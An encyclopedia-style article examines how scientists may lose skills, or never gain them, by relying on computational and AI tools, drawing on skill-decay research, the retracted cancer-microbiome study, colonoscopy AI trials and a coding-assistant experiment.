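# Deskilling of scientists through reliance on computational and AI research tools

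## What it means for a scientist to lose a skill to a tool

Deskilling is a decline in what people can do without a tool, caused by relying on it. For scientists, the main worry is losing the ability to tell whether a computed result is right. Scientists have handed calculation to electronic computers since the 1940s, through statistical packages, simulation codes and computer algebra systems (software such as Mathematica or Maple that manipulates formulas). Much of what they run is inherited code, which is research code that someone else wrote and its present users do not fully understand. In the 2020s they added language models, AI systems trained on text that answer questions and write prose and code. A scientist who has a language model write, change or explain code is using it as a coding assistant. All of this is cognitive offloading, which means letting an external aid do mental work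 that one would otherwise do oneself.

When scientists hand a task to a tool, they usually lose nothing that anyone would miss. The loss matters when the tool returns something wrong and the people using it lack the knowledge to notice, or have the knowledge and do not apply it. A case from cancer research shows some of what that knowledge includes.

### Microbes that were not in the tumours

Poore and colleagues (2020), in *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, searched sequencing data from 33 types of cancer for bacterial and viral DNA. They reported that most major cancers had a distinctive microbial signature, and they trained machine-learning models to tell the cancers apart by these signatures. Most of the models were 95 to 100% accurate. A blood test for cancer seemed within reach, and a start-up, Micronoma, formed around the work.

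Some experienced genomicists looked at which microbes the models depended on and did not believe the result. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) explain in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* that the models included species nobody had reported in humans, some known only from the ocean, plants or extreme environments. One of the group's laboratories had developed Kraken, the program the first team used to assign each read (a short stretch of sequenced DNA) to a species. The group went back to the raw data and found two faults.

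One error was in how the reads were counted. Sequencing a tumour yields mostly human DNA, and the first team had kept only the reads that failed to match a human reference genome. This filter still left an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads per sample in the three cancers that Gihawi and colleagues re-examined. Kraken then compared the remaining reads with a database of almost 60,000 microbial genomes. Many of these were drafts, which often contain human DNA mislabelled as bacterial, and the database had no human genome for the human reads to match instead. In the bladder cancer samples, the count for *Streptococcus* averaged 560,000 reads in the original analysis and 36 in the re-analysis.

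The other fault came from a correction meant to remove differences between batches of samples. Only one of 17,625 samples contained any reads from the virus genus *Hepandensovirus*. After the correction, 71 of the 79 samples of one adrenal cancer had the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 of the remaining samples had a value that low. The correction had in effect labelled the adrenal samples, and the virus became the most heavily weighted feature in one of the models for recognising that cancer.

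All the authors agreed to retract the paper in June 2024, after other papers had cited it 610 times, according to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024). Other researchers had downloaded the faulty counts and published findings from them in at least a dozen studies, the critics noted in a later paper, *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*. The original team has defended its conclusions in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* and points to validation in an independent set of patients.

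The critics began to doubt the result when they asked whether these organisms live in people, a quick sanity check that any correct result must pass. Checking whether the raw counts for the top-ranked virus differed between cancers would have been nearly as quick. Neither check requires machine learning. The case is a fair example of the error that deskilling would let through, but it doesn't prove deskilling, because nobody has measured what the original team could do unaided, and skilled people miss such things too.

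### Decay, failure to acquire, and neglect

A scientist may miss such an error because of skill decay, the loss of a learned skill through lack of practice. For example, a geneticist who used to inspect raw counts might stop when an automated pipeline takes over, and ten years later no longer remember what suspicious counts look like. A student who joins the same laboratory after that might never learn to recognize them, because the pipeline does the work that would have taught the skill. This is called failure to acquire. In a third case, neglect, the scientist still has the skill and could find the fault in a minute, but does not look because the software has been right so many times before. The tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is known as automation bias.

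Strictly speaking, neglect is not deskilling, because it leaves unaided performance (how well a person does the task without the tool) unchanged. It belongs in the same discussion because it lets the same errors into print, and because researchers who skip a check also get no practice at it. In *Recalibrating Academic Expertise in the Age of Generative AI*, Lin and Sohail describe a loop of this kind, in which a language model keeps giving satisfactory answers, verifying them comes to seem more of a burden, and researchers gradually disengage. Their essay is about where the habit could lead and contains no measurements of scientists.

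Testing scientists without the tool can distinguish these cases. A scientist who has only been neglectful performs as well as before, while one whose skill has decayed performs worse. A trainee who never learned the skill has no earlier performance to compare with, so the shortfall shows only in comparison with people who learned without the tool. The remedies also differ. Requiring somebody to look at the raw counts will cure neglect but do very little for a person who cannot read them.

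### Producing a result and checking it

Producing a result and checking it require much of the same knowledge, including an understanding of the method, but not all of it. To produce the microbial counts, a person had to obtain the data, choose settings, run Kraken and apply the correction. A person checking the counts needed some idea beforehand of which organisms turn up in human tissue, in roughly what numbers, and how a contaminated database affects the totals. Such expectations matter far more for checking than for producing, and scientists build up much of them by producing results themselves and finding out which ones were wrong.

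Software can do nearly all the work of producing results and leave the scientist to check them. Output rises, but the scientist no longer gets the experience that used to renew their expectations of what results should look like. This effect is strongest in black-box use, where the scientist runs software without knowing its method, assumptions or default settings.

Some arithmetic shows how an accurate tool can still make matters worse. Let *e* be the share of results that are wrong, and *c* the share of those wrong results that somebody catches. The undetected-error rate, the share of results that are wrong and that nobody catches, is then

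*u* = *e* × (1 − *c*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory working by hand completes 20 analyses a year, gets 10% of them wrong and catches 80% of its mistakes. Errors then go undetected in 2% of its analyses, or 0.4 a year. New software lets it complete 100 analyses a year and halves the error rate to 5%, but the staff are out of practice and now catch only 40% of the mistakes. Errors now go undetected in 3% of analyses, or three a year. The average published result is less reliable than before, even though the software did every step it took over better than the staff had.

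Undetected errors become more common if the missed share, 1 − *c*, grows by a larger factor than *e* shrinks. In the example, the missed share tripled while *e* halved. If the software had cut the error rate to 1%, the undetected-error rate would have fallen to 0.6% despite the weaker checking. Whether losing a checking skill does harm therefore depends on quantities that laboratories seldom record.

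### Where the idea comes from

In economics, deskilling is a property of jobs. Braverman (1974), in *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, traced it to what he called the separation of conception from execution, in which managers take over the planning of work and leave workers to carry it out. One of his examples is the engineer Frederick Taylor, who in 1880 began twenty-six years of metal-cutting experiments. Taylor studied how twelve variables, such as the hardness of the metal and the depth of the cut, combine in work on a lathe. He reduced the results to a kind of slide rule, and his machinists then had to follow instructions derived from it instead of using their own judgement. Braverman thought that mental work also divides into conception and execution. "The more science is incorporated into technology, the less science the worker possesses," he said in a lecture, though he blamed this on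 the organisation of work, not the machinery.

The account fits scientists only in part. Nobody orders biologists to stop looking at raw data, and many researchers choose their own software. But in a field where a handful of people write the packages that everyone else runs, it is easy to recognise a division between the few who know why a procedure works and the many who carry it out.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about process plants and flight decks, focuses on the competence of the individual operator. Designers automate a plant because they regard people as unreliable, and then rely on people to step in when the automation fails. Something is usually wrong with the process at that point, so the operator needs more skill than average, despite having had less practice. A formerly experienced operator who has spent years watching an automated process "may now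 be an inexperienced one".

Bainbridge's paper is best remembered for its account of decay, but it also covers the other routes to losing a skill. Bainbridge argued that knowledge of a process develops only through use and feedback on whether it worked. The first people to supervise automated plants relied on their earlier experience of running them by hand, which later generations could not be expected to have. The paper also describes neglect, in which operators fail to monitor effectively a system that has behaved acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log is a poor remedy, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Monitoring is also difficult because the monitor has to know what correct behaviour would look like. Where the computer works faster and accounts for more factors than a person can, the monitor can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable.

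Scientists have weeks to respond to a problem, while a plant operator may have only seconds. But scientists' errors are harder to notice, because a wrong read count looks much like a right one, while a badly controlled plant often oscillates or sets off an alarm.

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), the philosopher Paul Humphreys identified a limit on scientists' knowledge that practice cannot remove. He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether the output is justified. It is essentially opaque if the person could not know them all, given the kind of creature they are. Most simulations are essentially opaque because they involve too many computations, carried out too fast, for any person or group to follow. This is as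 true for experts as for novices, so opacity is not a kind of deskilling. But it prevents scientists from checking every step, so they have to rely more on external tests of the output.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that the phrase "epistemically relevant elements" is unclear. A scientist may well know every element of a simulation if it is divided into a few large steps, but if it is divided into single additions, it becomes doubtful that each one is relevant. Beisbart prefers to treat opacity as a matter of degree, based on how difficult people find it to know and understand why a method produces its outcomes. He also points to philosophers who hold that opaque simulations can still produce knowledge.

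The cancer study shows why it helps to think in degrees. The bladder cancer files that Gihawi and colleagues downloaded held about five billion reads that had not matched the human genome, and no one could have traced by hand how Kraken classified them. But anyone who knew to ask could have found out whether the database included a human genome. Black-box use is ignorance of this second kind, about things a user could check, and training can reduce it.

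### Illusions of understanding

Lost practice and opaque software are more dangerous when scientists don't know where their own understanding stops. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that AI tools make this harder to know. From recent publications about AI in research, they identified four roles that people hope it will fill. An "Oracle" digests the literature and suggests hypotheses, a "Surrogate" supplies data in place of human participants or other natural systems, a "Quant" analyses data too large or complex for people, and an "Arbiter" evaluates papers and proposals. In each role, the tool is attractive because people expect it to overcome scientists' limited time, attention and objectivity, and they argue that this expectation also makes it easy to trust.

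People who depend on the knowledge of others tend to mistake it for their own. Experiments have found that people who search the internet for explanations overestimate what they themselves know, and that students who answer test questions with AI assistance do the same. Similarly, a scientist whose model predicts a phenomenon accurately may believe that she understands it, an example of what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Messeri and Crockett add two illusions that can affect a whole field. Scientists may mistake the hypotheses that AI tools can test for all the testable hypotheses, and they may assume that the tools have no standpoint, or represent every standpoint, when the tools reflect the standpoints of their makers and training data. Messeri and Crockett warn that science could enter a phase in which "we produce more but understand less".

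An illusion of this kind is a mistake about one's own competence, and a scientist can have it without losing any skill. It matters for checking because a scientist who wrongly thinks she understands a result has no reason to take it to a colleague who can judge it, as she could if she knew she couldn't judge it herself.

Messeri and Crockett make this argument without having tested any scientists. They extrapolate in part from studies of students and members of the public, and they list as an open question whether expertise in a field protects against the illusions. They also allow that the risks may be low when researchers use AI for work within their own competence, such as code they could have written themselves given the time. Their claim that more sophisticated models will not overcome the illusions is plausible but may go too far, because a more accurate model leaves fewer errors for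 a user under these illusions to miss.

### What would count as proof

To show that a tool has deskilled people, a researcher would have to measure their unaided performance before they came to rely on it and again afterwards, and take the same two measurements from a comparison group that did without. The estimate of the effect is the change among the users minus the change among the others:

*D* = (users after − users before) − (others after − others before).

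When higher scores mean better performance, a negative *D* suggests deskilling. If people use the tool during the test, the score measures the joint performance of person and software. If there is no earlier measurement, low scores among heavy users may mean only that weaker performers rely on tools more. Without the comparison group, a fall in scores could come from age, harder cases or a change in the test. Randomly assigning people to the two groups would strengthen the inference further. Trainees have no earlier level to fall from, so the inference for them depends mostly on the comparison group. A test of checking skill should ask people to find errors in finished work, because someone may still be able to produce an analysis but be poor at judging one.

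Some evidence from medicine comes fairly close to showing this kind of skill loss. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, reports a 2025 study of endoscopists who routinely used AI assistance during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, their detection rate for precancerous lesions fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of about a fifth. The study measured unaided performance in real clinical work, which is the right test of whether a skill has declined. The two rates alone cannot establish the cause, since the patients or the workload may also have changed. Ruling that out would require a comparison with similar doctors who never had the software.

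Most of the evidence about scientists falls short even of this. Much of it is either case history, like the retracted cancer study, or scientists' own reports of their habits and worries, which are a poor guide to what a person can still do if Messeri and Crockett are right. Skill loss is also harder to measure in a laboratory than in a clinic, which can count the lesions each endoscopist finds. A laboratory often does not know the right answer to its research question, and it rarely records how many mistakes its members caught before new software arrived, so there is usually no earlier measurement to compare against.

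## How fast unpractised skills fade

Psychologists who study skill decay teach people a task, such as typing, juggling or inserting a breathing tube, and test them when the training ends. This gives the psychologists a baseline, which laboratories usually lack. They test the learners again after a period without practice, called the retention interval.

Some tasks are scored in seconds and others in errors, so researchers convert the change into an effect size, measured in standard deviations (SD):

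*d* = (mean score at retest − mean score at the end of training) / standard deviation of the scores.

If learners average 80 points at the end of a course, with a standard deviation of 10, and 70 points a year later, then *d* is −1. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the average learner now does about as well as someone at the 16th percentile did when the course ended. A loss of that size might be harmless among surgeons who were all excellent but dangerous among those who had barely passed, so *d* alone is not enough to judge whether people can still do the job.

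### Estimates from pooled studies

Arthur and colleagues (1998) pooled 189 data points from 53 articles in the best-known meta-analysis of skill decay, which Tatel (2023) reviews in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*. The average loss grew from almost nothing on the day of training (*d* = −0.01) to about *d* = −1.4 after more than a year without practice. Performance fell further on tasks scored for accuracy (−1.02) than for speed (−0.33), and further on cognitive tasks than on physical ones. Both findings are discouraging for scientists, because checking a result is cognitive work in which accuracy matters more than speed.

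The losses did not grow steadily, though. They averaged 1.01 SD after one to seven days, 0.65 after one to three months and 1.39 after three to six months. The averages vary because each comes from different studies of different tasks, not because people regained skills without practice. Half the data points came from intervals of a week or less, and only three came from intervals of more than a year. Tatel gives the average for those three as −1.40 in one place and −1.27 in another.

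Tatel and Ackerman (2025), in *Procedural skill retention and decay*, analysed 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports and fitted a straight line relating skill loss to the length of the retention interval. Accuracy fell by 0.08 SD, and speed by 0.06 SD, for each month in which people seldom or never used the skill. People lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed.

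At the monthly rate of 0.08 SD, a skill unused for 12 months loses 0.96 SD of accuracy, enough to take an average performer to about the 17th percentile. The full estimate is somewhat larger because the fitted line does not start at zero. In Tatel's thesis, an earlier version of the same analysis, the line starts at a loss of 0.25 SD and reaches 1.18 SD at 12 months. Training had raised accuracy by 1.49 SD on average, so about a fifth of the gain would remain after 12 months.

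| Months of little or no use | Estimated loss of accuracy (SD) | Training gain remaining (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.48 | 1.01 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 12 | 1.18 | 0.31 |
| 15 | 1.42 | 0.07 |
| 24 | 2.12 | −0.63 |

The last row cannot be right, because it would mean that after two years people do worse than before they were trained, whereas someone who has forgotten everything is only back to being a beginner. The true curve must flatten somewhere, but only 14 of the 493 retention intervals were longer than a year, too few to show where. Tatel excluded two studies with intervals of five and ten years because they would have skewed the fit. Curved functions fitted the accuracy results better, but they implied that skill eventually returns without practice, so Tatel kept the straight line.

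Even within its range, the line poorly predicts how fast any particular skill fades. The length of the interval explained only about 14% of the variation among the accuracy results. People kept real-world skills better than laboratory ones, and they kept more accuracy if they occasionally had a chance to perform the skill. The average may also understate the loss. Many retests consisted of several attempts, so people were relearning the task while researchers scored them, and 378 of the 1,352 effect sizes in the thesis showed an improvement.

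Tatel and Ackerman studied only skills with a motor component, which is a bigger problem for this question. The thesis excludes multiple-choice tests and reciting a procedure from memory. It also doesn't cover deriving an equation or judging whether a statistical model suits the data, so applying the figure of 0.08 a month to such work is extrapolation.

Some evidence suggests that purely mental skills fade faster at first. Tatel applied the 1998 method to studies from the same period, but only to skills with a motor component, and found that accuracy fell by 0.13 SD within the first week, compared with about 1 SD in the older analysis. However, the mental tasks in that analysis included memorising nonsense syllables, which Tatel suspects people forget quickly because they are so artificial. A physicist's habit of checking units has little in common with such tasks, so it may not fade as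 fast.

### Mathematics kept for fifty years

Bahrick and Hall studied knowledge that scientists use in *Lifetime Maintenance of High School Mathematics Content* (1991), which the psychologist Daniel Willingham describes in *Do Students Remember What They Learn in School?* (American Educator, 2015). More than 1,000 people took algebra tests. Some had just finished a high-school course, and others had taken one as many as 74 years earlier.

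People who took college mathematics at the level of calculus or above lost very little of their school algebra over half a century, even if they didn't rehearse it. People who had done equally well at school but took no college mathematics fell to near chance over the same period. Grades and aptitude scores predicted test performance well but had almost no effect on how quickly the knowledge declined.

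The usual explanation is overlearning, which means continuing to practise something after one can already do it. Calculus students no longer study algebra, but they keep rearranging equations in their homework for years. Bahrick emphasised the length of time. According to Education Week's *Psychologist Examines Retention of Mathematical Knowledge* (1991), he argued that people would retain much more over a lifetime if they learned mathematics over a longer period. A sequence of courses provides both more practice and more time, so the study cannot separate their effects. Students were also not randomly assigned to calculus, and those who chose it may have differed from the others in ways that school grades do not capture.

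Physics students show a similar pattern over shorter periods. Willingham reports a study in which seniors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took an exam very similar to the mechanics final they had taken as freshmen. The biology majors had lost about 55% of their ability to solve the problems, while the physics majors had lost none. But the physics majors' understanding of the concepts had declined by 25%, which is a problem for anyone who has to judge someone else's answer.

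People who learn more at first do not necessarily forget more slowly. *A Tale of Two Curricula* (2009) includes a test of students at Carnegie Mellon University at various times after an introductory electromagnetism course. Students from one curriculum had learned more than those from the other and still knew more later, but both groups lost knowledge at about the same rate. Using knowledge again seems to protect it. In *A longitudinal study of student conceptual understanding in Electricity and Magnetism* (2009), physics majors' understanding faded only moderately between their first and third years, a period when their other courses kept touching on the subject.

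Forgetting of course knowledge also slows over time, which a straight line does not capture. Willingham describes adults who had taken a college course in cognitive psychology up to ten and a half years earlier. They recognised concepts and names with 80% accuracy after three months and 65% after three years, and their accuracy declined little after that.

If these results carry over to research, a scientist who did algebra by hand throughout a degree and a doctorate will probably retain the skill through many years of using software instead. A skill learned in a single project, such as recognising suspicious read counts in raw sequencing data, is much more likely to fade. Nobody has tested this comparison on working scientists.

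### Relearning what has faded

A low score at a retest does not mean the skill is gone for good. Some of the earliest researchers on the subject experimented on themselves. Tatel recounts a study in which a psychologist named Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then practised again for 11 days. He and others who tried this were worse when they resumed than when they had stopped, but they regained their old level in much less time than they had first taken to reach it.

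People can relearn something they have forgotten faster than they could learn it from scratch. Psychologists call this savings in relearning, and it applies to knowledge as well as movement. Willingham describes a study of former missionaries who had learned Japanese or Korean between one and 45 years earlier. Researchers found 16 words that each missionary had forgotten, then taught them those words and 16 invented ones. The missionaries learned the forgotten words much more quickly than the invented ones, although they had just shown no memory of them on a test.

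Being able to relearn a skill quickly helps less in an emergency, because a nurse who is rusty at resuscitation has to get the first compressions right. A scientist can usually take an afternoon to reread a textbook, so a rusty research skill is easy to restore if the scientist suspects it has faded. People who never learned the skill don't have this advantage and must learn it from scratch.

### Pilots and accountants

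In most experiments on skill decay, people stop doing the task. Scientists who hand work to software, however, keep doing their job while the tool performs part of it. Airline pilots have worked this way for decades.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots with less and less automation. With the autopilot off, the pilots steered by following the computer's instructions. With the flight director off as well, they had to work out their direction from the instruments. Finally, the researchers shut off everything, and the crews had to keep track in their heads of where they were and where they should be going, which Casner described to Inside Science as "flat-out intellectual work."

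The pilots' instrument scanning and control of the aircraft were mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised, as Werfelman (2015) also reports in *Use It or Lose It*. The pilots had more frequent and more serious problems keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Performance on these tasks was related to how often their thoughts wandered from the job while the automation was on.

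This roughly fits the meta-analyses and the algebra study, if handling an aircraft is so heavily overlearned that years of light practice do it little harm. It is also worrying for scientists who need to check a tool's output, because recognising a wrong output is more like recognising a failed instrument than like steering. But the researchers compared skills with one another, not the same pilots before and after years of automation, so some of the weakness may have been there all along. The link with wandering thoughts also suggests that supervising a machine attentively might preserve some of the skill, though it could equally be that pilots with a weaker grasp of the flight find it harder to pay attention.

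Evidence from office work is scarcer. In 2018 the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his colleagues published a study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When the accountants lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026). Accounting resembles scientific work more than flying does, because it consists of applying rules to figures. But the study covers only one group and cannot be used to calculate how fast skills fade. It may also be difficult to distinguish accountants who had forgotten the procedures from any who joined after the system was introduced and had never done them by hand.

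### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The colonoscopy study mentioned earlier, in which doctors found fewer precancerous growths without AI than they had before they began using it, comes closer to measuring how fast skills fade. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish centres that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021. The system marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

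The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months afterwards. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the system arrived, to let the doctors get used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been in practice for an average of nearly 28 years. The researchers measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

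Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 AI-free examinations (22.4%) afterwards. The drop of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. The number per examination of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, did not change.

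Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled over the same period, from 795 to 1,382, and that tired or hurried doctors may find less. Budzyń and colleagues list the increase in workload among their study's limitations. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists.

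The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. At the centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, the rate fell by 12.1 points. Unusually high figures tend to be followed by more ordinary ones whatever happens in between, and the researchers accept that this could explain the large falls at the centres that started high.

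Osmani's other objection was that three months is a very short time to lose a skill built up over 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues had defended the short period by arguing that experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in that time for other reasons. The same reasoning makes it less likely that the AI eroded their skills. The doctors had also kept practising, averaging 34 examinations each without AI in the second period, against 42 in the first. Lack of practice, which caused the decay in all the experiments described so far, can hardly explain a drop of a fifth in performance.

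A change in attention is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off, and they cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when a detection system was running. This would be closer to neglect than to loss of skill. The Polish figures fit either explanation, because doctors would find fewer adenomas in routine work whether they were looking less carefully or had forgotten how to look. Telling the two apart would take a test in which the doctors knew they were being scored and had every reason to try.

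Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, better than the 22.4% they managed without it in the same months but no better than the 28.4% before the system was introduced. A pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials had found that such systems raise detection by about 8 percentage points. The busier schedule or different mix of patients may have lowered detection both with and without AI, the doctors may have become less watchful even with the AI running, or the AI may have added little in these clinics. Budzyń and colleagues raise another possibility, that the randomised trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without it.

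In a letter with the same title as the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) questioned what the fall meant, without disputing it. They argued that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and focus more on other parts. This "skill reallocation", in their view, is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed for when the tool fails or misleads. They recommended regularly working with the AI off and keeping separate records of performance with and without it. In their reply, the Polish team described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real.

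### Attempts to find the effect again

So far no other study has confirmed the Polish result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the work of Budzyń and colleagues. Two longer studies of colonoscopy have found no decline.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. Mori was also an author of the Polish study. This study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and then fell to 36.3%, though after adjustment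 the last figure was no different from the first.

For the experienced doctors, the estimated odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before it was introduced, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This is compatible with a small decline, but not with one as large as in Poland, where the adjusted odds fell to 0.69 of their earlier value. The comparison is imperfect because the Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 mm. If the Polish doctors were mainly missing small growths, as the steady number of advanced adenomas suggests, the Norwegian study could have missed the same decline. The less experienced doctors were also still learning. Their last phase came on average almost two years after their first colonoscopy in the study, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss of skill.

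The other study, from a single Japanese centre, tracked 53 endoscopists over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors who started with a detection rate of 25% or more kept improving in examinations without AI, and the others showed no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the journal Endoscopy, welcomed the result but noted that the research team included developers of the AI system and that the study included no beginners. In the Japanese data, doctors also found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. A letter to the same journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggests that the AI may draw their attention to trivial growths. That would be a problem with how doctors work with the tool, not a loss of unaided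 skill.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a difference in study design could explain why their result differs from the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The loss of skill may therefore fade once the tool is gone. The Japanese study fits this explanation less well, because its doctors also worked with and without AI during the same period and did not get worse. Even if the explanation is correct, it offers little reassurance about scientists, because they seldom give up a program that works and so, like the Polish doctors, keep using it throughout their careers.

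## Skills that trainees never acquire

Experienced endoscopists learned to find polyps before software marked them on a screen, but a doctoral student who starts research with a coding assistant may never write code unaided. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* is named after a recent nickname for this failure to acquire a skill.

### What routine work teaches

Doctoral students spend much of their time cleaning data, debugging code, repeating known calculations and drafting text. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026), which draws on evidence from PhD researchers, describes research tasks during a PhD as both advancing the research and training the student. A tool can advance the research without training the student.

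Suppose a student averages the July temperatures from five weather stations. Four report about 16 °C, but the fifth reports in Fahrenheit and gives 61, so the average comes out at 25, which is too warm for the region. The student plots the readings, sees one station far above the rest, and after an hour finds the unit in a file header. The only change to the paper is a corrected column, but the student now knows what mixed units look like in a plot and will probably recognise them in somebody else's. Repeating a published calculation teaches in a similar way, with the advantage that the student can check the result against a known answer.

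When a student's data mix units, a coding assistant might convert them without comment and return the correct average. The student then never sees a wrong average and has no reason to look for its cause. Reading the finished code is a poor substitute for finding the error, because working code gives little idea of what a wrong result looks like.

Trainees don't always learn from routine work. A student who never plots the readings will report 25 °C and learn nothing, because someone or something has to expose the error first.

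*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) draws on a long-standing distinction in psychology between performance, how well people do during practice, and learning, what they can still do later. Practice feels harder when people have to recall things, monitor their own work and correct mistakes, but the learning often lasts longer. Psychologists call these conditions desirable difficulties. An assistant that removes them may improve performance while reducing learning.

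Difficulty helps only if the learner can act on it. Fan cites a semester-long trial with 329 participants, who had about three times the odds of revising their work when AI feedback told them what to fix as when prompts only asked them to reflect. Similarly, a student who has no idea what an error message means may not learn much from it.

### A trial with software engineers

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software engineers about an hour to work with Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that was new to them and is used to write Python programs that do several things at once. All the engineers had instructions and web search. A randomly chosen half also had an assistant built on the language model GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the complete solution on request.

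Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. The first was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and the second was to retrieve records and handle missing ones. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on the concepts they had just used. They had to find faults in code, work out what code does, and explain the ideas behind the library.

The AI group averaged 50% and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study. The paper gives a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The effect size was 0.74 SD, but with so few people, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance, although four of the 26 engineers without AI ran out of time on the second task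 and nobody with AI did.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions, the ones closest to checking a tool's output, and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. Their screen recordings suggest that engineers without AI may have learned more about debugging because they had more errors to fix. The median engineer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the median engineer with AI. Many errors were typing slips, which teach little, but others came from misunderstanding Trio. For example, a programmer who forgets to "await" a function gets a warning, and has to find out what awaiting does to get rid of it. Engineers with the assistant ran into far fewer errors of this sort. The trial did not randomise how many errors people ran into, so it cannot prove this explanation.

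Shen and Tamkin also sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it debug or verify their code again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
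| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the engineers who worked without AI. The twelve in the first three rows averaged 33%. Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference, which suggests that thinking about the code mattered more than typing it. However, the engineers chose their own way of working, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more capable to begin with. Groups of two or three people are also too small to show which habit is best.

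### From engineers to doctoral students

Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite this trial as evidence about their own profession, warning that over-reliance on AI may deskill researchers, especially junior ones.

The engineers resemble doctoral students more than their experience suggests. Anthropic describes them as mostly junior, but the paper's figures show that more than half had been coding for seven years or more. At every level of experience, those without AI did better on the quiz. The engineers were learners because the library was unfamiliar, and doctoral students meet unfamiliar methods all the time.

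The engineers received a flat fee, were told to work as fast as they could, and might never use Trio again, whereas a doctoral student works on one subject for years and has a supervisor who may notice what the student hasn't learned. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure whether the AI group would have caught up the next time they used the library. But Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with coding agents, which leave people less to do than chat assistants do.

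The trial supports only the claim that doing an unfamiliar task with AI can leave people worse at finding faults in that kind of work. It provides no estimate of how much weaker a student would be at the end of a doctorate. There is some evidence that such losses can last for weeks. Fan describes an experiment with 120 people in which those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points below the others on a surprise test 45 days later.

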